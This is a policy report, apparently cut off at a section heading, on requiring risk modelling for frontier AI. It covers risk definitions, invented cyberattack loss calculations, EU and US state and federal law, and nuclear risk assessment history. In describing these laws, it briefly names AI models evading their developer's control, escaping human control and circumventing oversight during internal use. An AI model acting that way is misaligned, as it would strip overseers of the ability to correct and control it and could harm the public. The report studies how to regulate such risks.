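# Mandatory risk modelling for advanced AI: who should require it, set its rules, audit it and publish it

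## What is risk modelling, and which decisions about it are open?

Risk modelling means setting out, step by step, how a source of danger could lead to harm, then estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and bank supervisors require forms of it from the companies they oversee. The practice is still new for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products built on them. Most governments have yet to settle whether the companies that train these models (frontier developers) must do it, who decides how it is done, how much risk is too much, who checks the work, and who gets to read it.

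### Hazards, harms and three questions

People who analyse risk for a living have struggled to agree on the word. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk" when the society was brand new. The committee worked for four years and then advised every author to pick a definition and explain it. His own answer was by then sixteen years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? One answer to all three is a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage. The risk is the full set of triplets:

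$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

The British product-safety regulator OPSS defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", where harm is the damage itself, such as deaths, injuries or lost money. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. An AI model that can write malicious software is also a hazard, and the risk it creates depends on who can use it, what they attack and what defences they meet.

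*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, applies this scheme to AI and splits the work into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm. Engineers have long used two kinds of diagram for this. An event tree starts from a first event and branches forward at each point where a safeguard holds or fails, while a fault tree starts from the harm and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Risk estimation then assigns the scenarios a likelihood and an amount of harm, along with the uncertainty in both. Touzet and colleagues want the two done together, because estimates made without scenarios miss whole routes to harm, and scenarios alone are little use to someone who has to weigh a risk against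 a cost.

Nobody can list every scenario. Critics raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American study that pioneered this kind of analysis for nuclear plants, and Kaplan and Garrick agreed. They proposed adding a category called "other" for everything the analysts have not thought of, and giving it its own probability. The main evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is informative for reactors because they have operated for many years. A newly released AI model has no comparable record, so the method is much less reassuring for AI.

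The last term is the risk threshold, the level of risk above which an activity is not acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, express it as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The threshold should be set before the risk is estimated, because a company that has already built its model can talk itself into accepting any estimate. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted the idea of acceptable risk. They argued that no risk is acceptable on its own, and that people take one on only for the benefits that come with it. A threshold therefore reflects a judgement about benefits even when it mentions only harm.

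### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that criminals make 50 AI-assisted attempts a year to break into the computers of large companies. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting in, and each intrusion has a 2% chance of causing a loss of $1 billion. (All of these figures are invented, and the example ignores smaller losses.) Then

$$50 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 = 0.1 \text{ such losses a year,}$$

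or one every ten years on average. The expected loss is 0.1 × $1 billion, which is $100 million a year.

Now a developer releases a model that makes attackers better at breaking in, and the 10% becomes 30%.

| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an attempt gets in | 10% | 30% |
| Intrusions a year | 5 | 15 |
| Chance that an intrusion causes a $1 billion loss | 2% | 2% |
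| $1 billion losses a year | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss a year | $100 million | $300 million |

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 such losses a year, or one every five years. The first result is below it and the second is above it. The developer could add safeguards and use the risk model to set a target for them. Solving 50 × *p* × 0.02 = 0.2 gives *p* = 20%, so the safeguards have to keep the attackers' success rate at or below 20%. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure centred on this step, in which a developer sets the tolerable risk, measures what its model can do, and from these works out how strong the safeguards must be.

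The $100 million figure is an expected value, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* computes as probability per year times damage. A certain loss of $100 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $100 billion have the same expected value, but no insurer would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates such cases. They preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the chance of reaching or exceeding it.

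The inputs are uncertain as well. If experts can only place the new model's success rate between 15% and 40%, the result runs from 0.15 to 0.4 losses a year, a range that includes the threshold of 0.2. A regulator that uses the best guess might approve a model that a regulator requiring 90% confidence would refuse. So a usable threshold has to include the required confidence level.

It also needs a stated unit. "0.1 a year" is a frequency, but Campos and colleagues prefer to write thresholds as a percentage chance of a given amount of damage per year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one $1 billion loss in a year is $1 - (1 - 0.002)^{50}$, about 9.5%, before the release and about 26% after it. But real attackers learn from their failures, and Touzet and colleagues warn that treating attempts as independent can understate the risk of an eventual breach.

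### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, for instance how many of a set of break-in exercises it completes. Developers commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the invented example, such a test would bear only on the success rate, and someone would still have to convert the score on exercises into a success rate against defended companies. Murray (2025), whose work Touzet and colleagues describe, tried asking cybersecurity experts to do this. If the new model made attacks so cheap that criminals attempted 100 a year instead of 50, the losses would double from 0.3 to 0.6 a year, but the test score would not change. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which outputs an amount of harm and its likelihood.

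Koessler and colleagues view capability tests more favourably. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions, and recommend that companies use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold, then rely mainly on the capability threshold because it is easier to check. In the example, companies would work out the level of skill at which attackers would pass the 20% mark, then test for it. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since companies would still need a risk model to derive the capability threshold from the risk threshold.

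Companies do not always supply that link. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies of AI developers. One of these policies defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It attaches no probability to that harm, so readers can learn which capabilities worry the company but not what chance of catastrophe it would accept. The policy scored 10% on the criterion for a partly quantitative risk tolerance.

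Risk models can also improve the tests. Jan and Charbel point out in a post on the forum LessWrong that a scenario identifies the tasks on which an attacker most needs help, so evaluators can build tests for those tasks. Touzet and colleagues complain that without a scenario, people tend to quantify whatever is easiest to measure.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Typically, the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator relies on it to decide whether to go ahead. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A safety case also needs an objective and a scope. In the paper's sample sketch, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills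 1,000 or more people below one in ten million a year, and the scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can use.

Touzet and colleagues object to replacing risk modelling with a safety case, because the writer of a safety case looks for the least evidence that makes the claim credible, while a risk modeller looks for ways things could go wrong. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that a persuasive case can hide failures that nobody has examined. They would therefore build the risk model separately and use it as evidence in the safety case. In the invented example, the developer might claim that its safeguards keep the rate of $1 billion losses at or below 0.2 a year. That figure would come from the risk model. In the safety case, the developer would have to defend the assumptions and evidence behind it, including the 50 attempts, the 2%, and the test results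 used for the success rate.

Touzet and colleagues go further and write that safety cases do not aim to estimate likelihood and severity, which seems too strong as a general claim. The sample objective from Buhl and colleagues is a yearly probability of mass death, and a developer must estimate that probability to claim it has met the objective. A safety case whose objective is not a probability can rest on tests, formal proofs or compliance with a standard instead of a risk model.

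### Probabilistic and deterministic analysis

Probabilistic analysis covers as many accident sequences as the analysts can think of and estimates how often each would occur. The invented example is a single sequence, but an analysis of a nuclear plant may contain thousands, from frequent minor faults to rare disasters. The analysts take their figures from failure records, component tests and expert judgement, and aim for realistic estimates without adding a safety margin. They produce a profile of the risk, such as the yearly frequency of damage to a reactor's core. To decide whether the plant is safe enough, someone has to compare that profile with a threshold.

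In deterministic analysis, the analyst takes a small, fixed set of severe but credible accidents and asks whether the system survives each of them under deliberately bad assumptions, without considering how likely each accident is. For a reactor, one such accident is a break in the cooling system at the same moment as the worst single failure of the safety equipment, and the emergency cooling must still prevent damage to the core. The result is pass or fail. A deterministic rule for the invented example might tell a company to assume that the intruder is already inside, however rarely that happens, and to show that it can restore its payment systems within a day.

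Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five use some mixture of deterministic and probabilistic methods. They argue that AI needs a mixture too, with deterministic proof for the gravest harms. They acknowledge that developers cannot provide such proof for current models, because nobody can list every credible accident for a system with so many uses, and training does not produce separate parts that an engineer could check one at a time.

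### The open questions

Touzet and colleagues leave the institutional choices to policymakers, on the ground that the answers depend on how much risk a society is willing to bear. They list these questions:

- Is risk modelling mandatory, and if so, who mandates it?
- Do developers have to follow particular standards, and who sets them?
- Should AI have an equivalent of ICAO or the IAEA?
- Who conducts the modelling?
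- Who audits it?
- Should the results be public?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It publishes safety standards that national regulators follow, and separately inspects nuclear material to verify that states do not divert it to weapons.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which governments agree on standards for civil aviation. Since 2013 those standards have included safety management systems, under which aviation organisations look for hazards and assess how likely and severe each one is.

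The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision plays a similar part in finance. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. Under the committee's charter, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), its decisions have no legal force, so national authorities have to write them into their own law.

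The answers to these questions constrain one another. If a regulator compares every developer's estimate with one threshold, developers need some common method to make their estimates comparable. If developers instead put their estimates into safety cases they write themselves, each can choose and defend its own method, and more of the responsibility stays with industry.

As an illustration, Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which regulators require developers to model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a preset threshold before certifying a system for deployment. In the invented example, the developer would report 0.3 losses a year, the auditors would test the assumptions behind that figure, and the regulator would withhold the certificate until safeguards reduced the figure to 0.2.

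The core of the sketch comes from Campos and colleagues, who also propose that regulators set the level of tolerable risk through a democratically legitimate process. The two papers share several authors, so they amount to one proposal. Touzet and colleagues add in their conclusion that developers could follow international guidelines, but they do not say which body should write them. The sketch also leaves open whether anyone besides the developer, the auditors and the regulator would see the results.

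## Where is AI risk modelling already required by law?

The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the risk of serious harm. None of these laws explicitly requires a risk model. An EU code of practice comes closest, calling for scenarios and estimates of probability and severity, but companies may choose not to follow it.

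Article 55 of the EU AI Act creates the EU duty, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detail. In the United States, the duties come from three statutes that share most of their wording: the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

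A duty to "assess" risk can require very little. Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals use a new model to break into large companies. The developer could test the model on some break-in exercises, write a page about the scores and call that an assessment. If the law also required scenarios, the developer would have to trace the steps from the model's release to a $1 billion loss. If the law required estimates as well, the developer would have to commit to a likelihood and an amount of harm, such as 0.3 such losses a year.

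| | Assess the risk | Build scenarios | Estimate probability and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No mention | No mention in the article, but the Act defines "risk" by both |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in numbers or in words |
| California SB 53 | Yes, under the developer's own framework | No mention | No mention |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, under the developer's own framework | No mention | No mention |
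| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, under the developer's own framework | No mention | No mention |

### The duty in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". These providers are broadly the companies that offer the most capable models on the EU market. The risks may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

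The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. Since the definition refers to the most advanced models, the level of capability that brings a company under the duty rises as the technology improves.

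The article requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It gives no comparable instructions for the risk assessment. The European Commission's official summary, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, is equally brief, listing "risk assessment and mitigation" alongside duties such as notifying the Commission.

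The Act still arguably requires more than a test report. Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and the Code's recitals refer signatories to that definition when they are in doubt about which risks count. A provider that reported only what its model can do would struggle to explain how it had assessed "risk" as the Act defines it. But the definition does not specify how precise the assessment must be, and a provider could plausibly meet it with a paragraph stating its judgement.

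### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's Code sets out a procedure for meeting the duty in Article 55. A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the procedure before placing the model on the market.

Four risks are compulsory for every signatory:

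- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

A signatory must also look for other risks, drawing on a long list of examples, from major accidents to concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, it must develop "appropriate" scenarios. The Code does not otherwise specify how many scenarios are needed or how detailed they must be.

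The analysis then has five parts, which may overlap. In the invented example, a developer might carry them out like this:

1. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews. This is where the figure of 50 attempts a year would come from.
2. It evaluates the model, for instance on break-in exercises.
3. It models the risk, building on its scenarios, and so connects the test results to intrusions and the intrusions to losses.
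4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
5. It monitors the model after release and looks for signs that the earlier assessment was wrong.

The Code defines "systemic risk modelling" more narrowly than usual, as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. It treats estimation as a separate step, whereas Touzet and colleagues use "risk modelling" for both steps. The difference has little practical effect, because signatories commit to both.

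Signatories to the Code "will estimate the probability and severity of harm", but their estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a numerical range for the probability with a range of damage in euros.

This latitude could hide a large change in risk. In the invented example, the new model raises the rate of $1 billion losses from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The developer could rate the risk "unlikely" and "high impact" both before and after the release, and the rating would not show that the rate had passed a threshold of 0.2. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the reports, would also see the results of the modelling and an explanation of the main assumptions. It would still struggle to compare two developers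 who both wrote "unlikely" but had different frequencies in mind.

There is also a case for this latitude. The recitals acknowledge that the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of some systemic risks. A company can at least begin to estimate attempted break-ins from past incidents, but it has no such record of models escaping human control. If a rule required numbers for every risk, some of them might mean very little.

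The Code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for both modelling and estimation. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. The standard should therefore rise as methods improve, without an amendment to the text. If quantitative models of cyber risk became clearly better than verbal ratings, the AI Office could argue that a signatory who still wrote "moderate" had fallen behind the state of the art. The signatory could reply that the Code expressly permits qualitative estimates, and the wording doesn't clearly settle which of them would be right.

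For each risk for which they define tiers, signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. Each signatory defines its own tiers in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates. So although a developer must estimate the probability and severity of a harm and take the estimate into account, its test of whether the risk is acceptable need not set a limit on either.

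The signatory records the tiers and forecasts in its Safety and Security Framework, a standing description of its procedures that it must share with the AI Office. It records its assessment of each model in a separate Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report includes the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. It must also explain why the signatory considers the risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

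A signatory must update the report when something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident or a material change in what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. A developer needs risk scenarios even to use this exception, because it must show, among other things, that it foresees no materially different risk scenario.

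### How binding the Code is

Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, they call the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. A company that declines to sign must still meet the duty in Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way.

According to the European Commission's text, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a signatory could follow every measure and still be found to have assessed its risks inadequately. A signatory that skipped the scenarios would break its commitment under the Code, but the Commission would presumably have to show a breach of the Act itself before it could penalise the company.

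EU law therefore requires risk assessment, while risk modelling is a commitment that companies make by signing the Code. The Code may still influence companies that have not signed it, because it is the most detailed official account of what a good assessment contains. A company that left out scenarios or estimates would likely be asked why its own method was good enough.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls. A power to demand information matters most for companies outside the Code, because signatories have already promised the AI Office their reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

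### Three state laws with a common core

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York took its developer categories from California. All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

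Only large frontier developers, as defined by a revenue test, must assess catastrophic risk. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The EU does not use a revenue test to define systemic risk. Small companies that sign its Code can write shorter reports, but they must still build scenarios and make estimates.

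The states impose the duty indirectly. California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for model capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

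These are capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would derive them from a limit on risk, but the statutes do not require this. A developer could comply by stating that it will add safeguards once its model solves a given share of break-in exercises, without explaining how that share relates to any number of successful attacks.

The New York State Senate's version requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, rather than how it "approaches" each one, as in California, and that difference could become important. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office may adopt rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, and it could probably use that power to ask for more information about each assessment. It is less clear whether the office could prescribe a method of risk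 modelling, since the text mentions reporting and publication but not methods.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | Enacted 29 September 2025, with no later start date in the text | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives summaries on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
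| Who enforces the framework duty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The effective dates are easy to confuse because the legislatures changed or staggered them. New York's original RAISE bill was to take effect 90 days after it became law. The amending act repealed and replaced the original article and moved the start to 1 January 2027, so older descriptions of RAISE concern a text that never came into force.

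Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and the act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duties on frameworks and annual independent audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets no separate date for publishing summaries of risk assessments. On a literal reading, developers must therefore publish them from January 2027, even though Illinois does not require the framework for those assessments until 2028. This may not matter much in practice, since the same companies need frameworks for California and New York anyway.

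### What the states count as catastrophic

The states define catastrophic risk much more narrowly than the EU defines systemic risk, so their duties to assess cover fewer risks. California's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which requires some judgement about likelihood, but the statute quantifies neither term. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

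The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This last condition would probably exclude the invented example. Criminals who choose the targets and direct the model at each step are supervising it, so even a loss well above $1 billion might fall outside the definition. The definition would cover the same criminals if they started an autonomous agent and then left it alone. Both cases count under the EU Code, because its entry on cyberattacks covers models that make attacks much easier for malicious people. The Code's fourth compulsory risk, harmful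 manipulation, has no counterpart in the state definition.

A developer that modelled only what the states require could therefore leave out a large class of misuse. It could also leave out harms that build up over many smaller incidents, since the 50 casualties or the $1 billion must come from a single incident. Fifteen intrusions that each cost $200 million would add up to $3 billion, but none of them would be a catastrophe under SB 53.

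### Models that stay inside the company

The states go further than the EU in regulating internal use of models. A company may use a powerful model internally, for example to write software or help train the next model, well before it offers it to customers. The three state laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months.

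The word "any" weakens this duty, which on its face requires a developer only to summarise the assessments it has made, not to make a new one each quarter. The duty to make assessments comes from the framework, whose content the developer chooses. In California, the developer can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the receiving office must agree to a different schedule. The summaries are confidential in all three states.

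The EU Act mainly concerns models that reach the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. The Code asks signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development, which covers models on their way to release. But a research model that a company never intends to sell appears to be outside the Act.

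### What the state attorneys general can enforce

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. New York's list of violations is nearly identical. The technology vendor Carahsoft reports that Illinois has the same penalties as New York and that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them.

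A poor risk assessment is not on the list. If a developer's framework promises an expert review of cyber risk, and the developer holds one that overlooks the most likely form of attack, it has still kept its promise. The Attorney General could argue that the published summary was misleading, but the law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Companies have a reason to promise less, because a demanding framework exposes them to more legal risk than a vague one.

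The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the duty to apply. Such a company might worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors, and both depend on what it has to publish.

Even so, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states and across the country. If so, American developers share a duty to assess catastrophic risk, but not to show the steps or the likelihood.

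### The federal government and the next Congress

President Trump's administration has opposed state rules of this kind. His executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" tells federal agencies to contest any state AI law they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in April 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets, and that the administration's later policy framework asks for federal law to override state laws on AI development. The order does not itself repeal any state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to legislate.

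Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in June 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It would require developers to conduct ongoing safety assessments, report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

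Unlike the state laws, that power would create a need for risk estimates. To justify an order, the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was possible and imminent, and a developer contesting the finding would need evidence about how likely the catastrophe was. "Ongoing safety assessments" could mean risk models or only repeated tests, depending on how Congress or the Commerce Department defined the term.

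The bill may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the bill, was reworking it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

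Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a policy framework that is still some way from becoming law. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require developers to promptly report material safety and security incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. These reports would supply data for risk models by showing how often safeguards fail in use, but the reporting duty would not require anyone to estimate the risk of future incidents.

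Other proposals would give government more of the work or halt development. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. During that pause, developers would have no release decisions for a risk model to support.

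The elections of November 2026 made a law of this kind more likely, though still not likely soon. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto what Congress passes. Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

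Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's law takes effect that month. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may keep moving faster than Congress, since Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments in November.

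## How do nuclear and aviation regulators use risk models?

Nuclear and aviation regulators use risk models alongside fixed tests, which a design must pass no matter how unlikely the accident they cover. The first full study of reactor risk came out in 1975, but US nuclear regulators did not require anyone to produce one until more than 13 years later, and then only for new designs.

### From a power cut to core damage

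The nuclear industry calls its risk models probabilistic risk assessments, or PRAs. *The Structure and Evolution of Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Risk-Informed Regulation*, a staff paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains that a PRA joins event trees to fault trees. Analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, and use fault trees to work out the chance that each safety system fails. Linking the trees lets them account for equipment that several systems depend on.

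Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Two diesel generators should then start, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases. But the generators share a fuel supply and a maintenance crew, so suppose that a common cause disables both of them once in every 1,000 attempts. The fault tree then gives

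$$P(\text{no diesel power}) \approx 0.02^2 + 0.001 = 0.0014$$

Batteries power the cooling for a few hours. If the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten, this sequence damages the core 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.0000042 times a year. The analysts repeat the calculation for other initiating events and add up the results.

| Initiating event | Times a year | Chance that the safeguards fail | Core damage per million years |
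|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.03 | 0.00014 | 4.2 |
| Small pipe break | 0.002 | 0.002 | 4.0 |
| Loss of normal water supply to the boilers | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 10.2 |

The total, about one in 100,000 years of operation, is the plant's core-damage frequency. Without the common cause, the power-cut sequence would contribute 1.2 instead of 4.2.

This calculation is a Level 1 PRA, which estimates how often the core is damaged but not the harm to people outside the plant. A Level 2 PRA adds the chance that the containment building fails and the amount of radioactive material that escapes. A Level 3 PRA adds weather, population and evacuation to estimate deaths, illness and economic loss. Core-damage frequency is therefore itself a proxy for harm, but its link to harm is much better understood than that of an AI model's test scores.

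The NRC staff separate uncertainty about the inputs, such as the 2% for the generators, from uncertainty about whether the model describes the plant correctly. They treat missing scenarios as a further problem, which more data on the known parts cannot solve. They guard against such scenarios with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on the analysts having thought of everything. The same paper notes that existing models concentrated on the reactor core, and proposes studying whole sites with several reactors. A model of a single core could not have described the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors.

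### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study that first applied this method to whole plants. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study, and the NRC, its successor as regulator, published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study has separate appendices on failure data and on failures with a common cause. The executive summary, which reached far more readers than the appendices, included charts that compared reactor accidents with meteorite strikes and dam failures.

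The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) approved of the method but criticised how Rasmussen's team had used it. In a press release on the review, the NRC listed the main complaints: the study had "greatly understated" the error bounds on its accident probabilities, its summary had lent itself to misuse, and Rasmussen's team had in some cases evaded cogent comments from critics or failed to acknowledge them.

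In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's study had overstated or understated the risk of reactors, but was sure it had understated the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a more favourable analysis by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high, but it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

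In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's study, WASH-1400, found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk, and the stuck valve at Three Mile Island was in effect a small leak. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident concluded from the study's figures that the industry should have expected such an accident within the 400 or so reactor-years it had already run. The study's ranking of dangers thus proved more useful than its estimate of total risk. NRC staff likewise describe the relative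 importance of different contributors as one of the most valuable results of a PRA.

### The slow path to a legal duty

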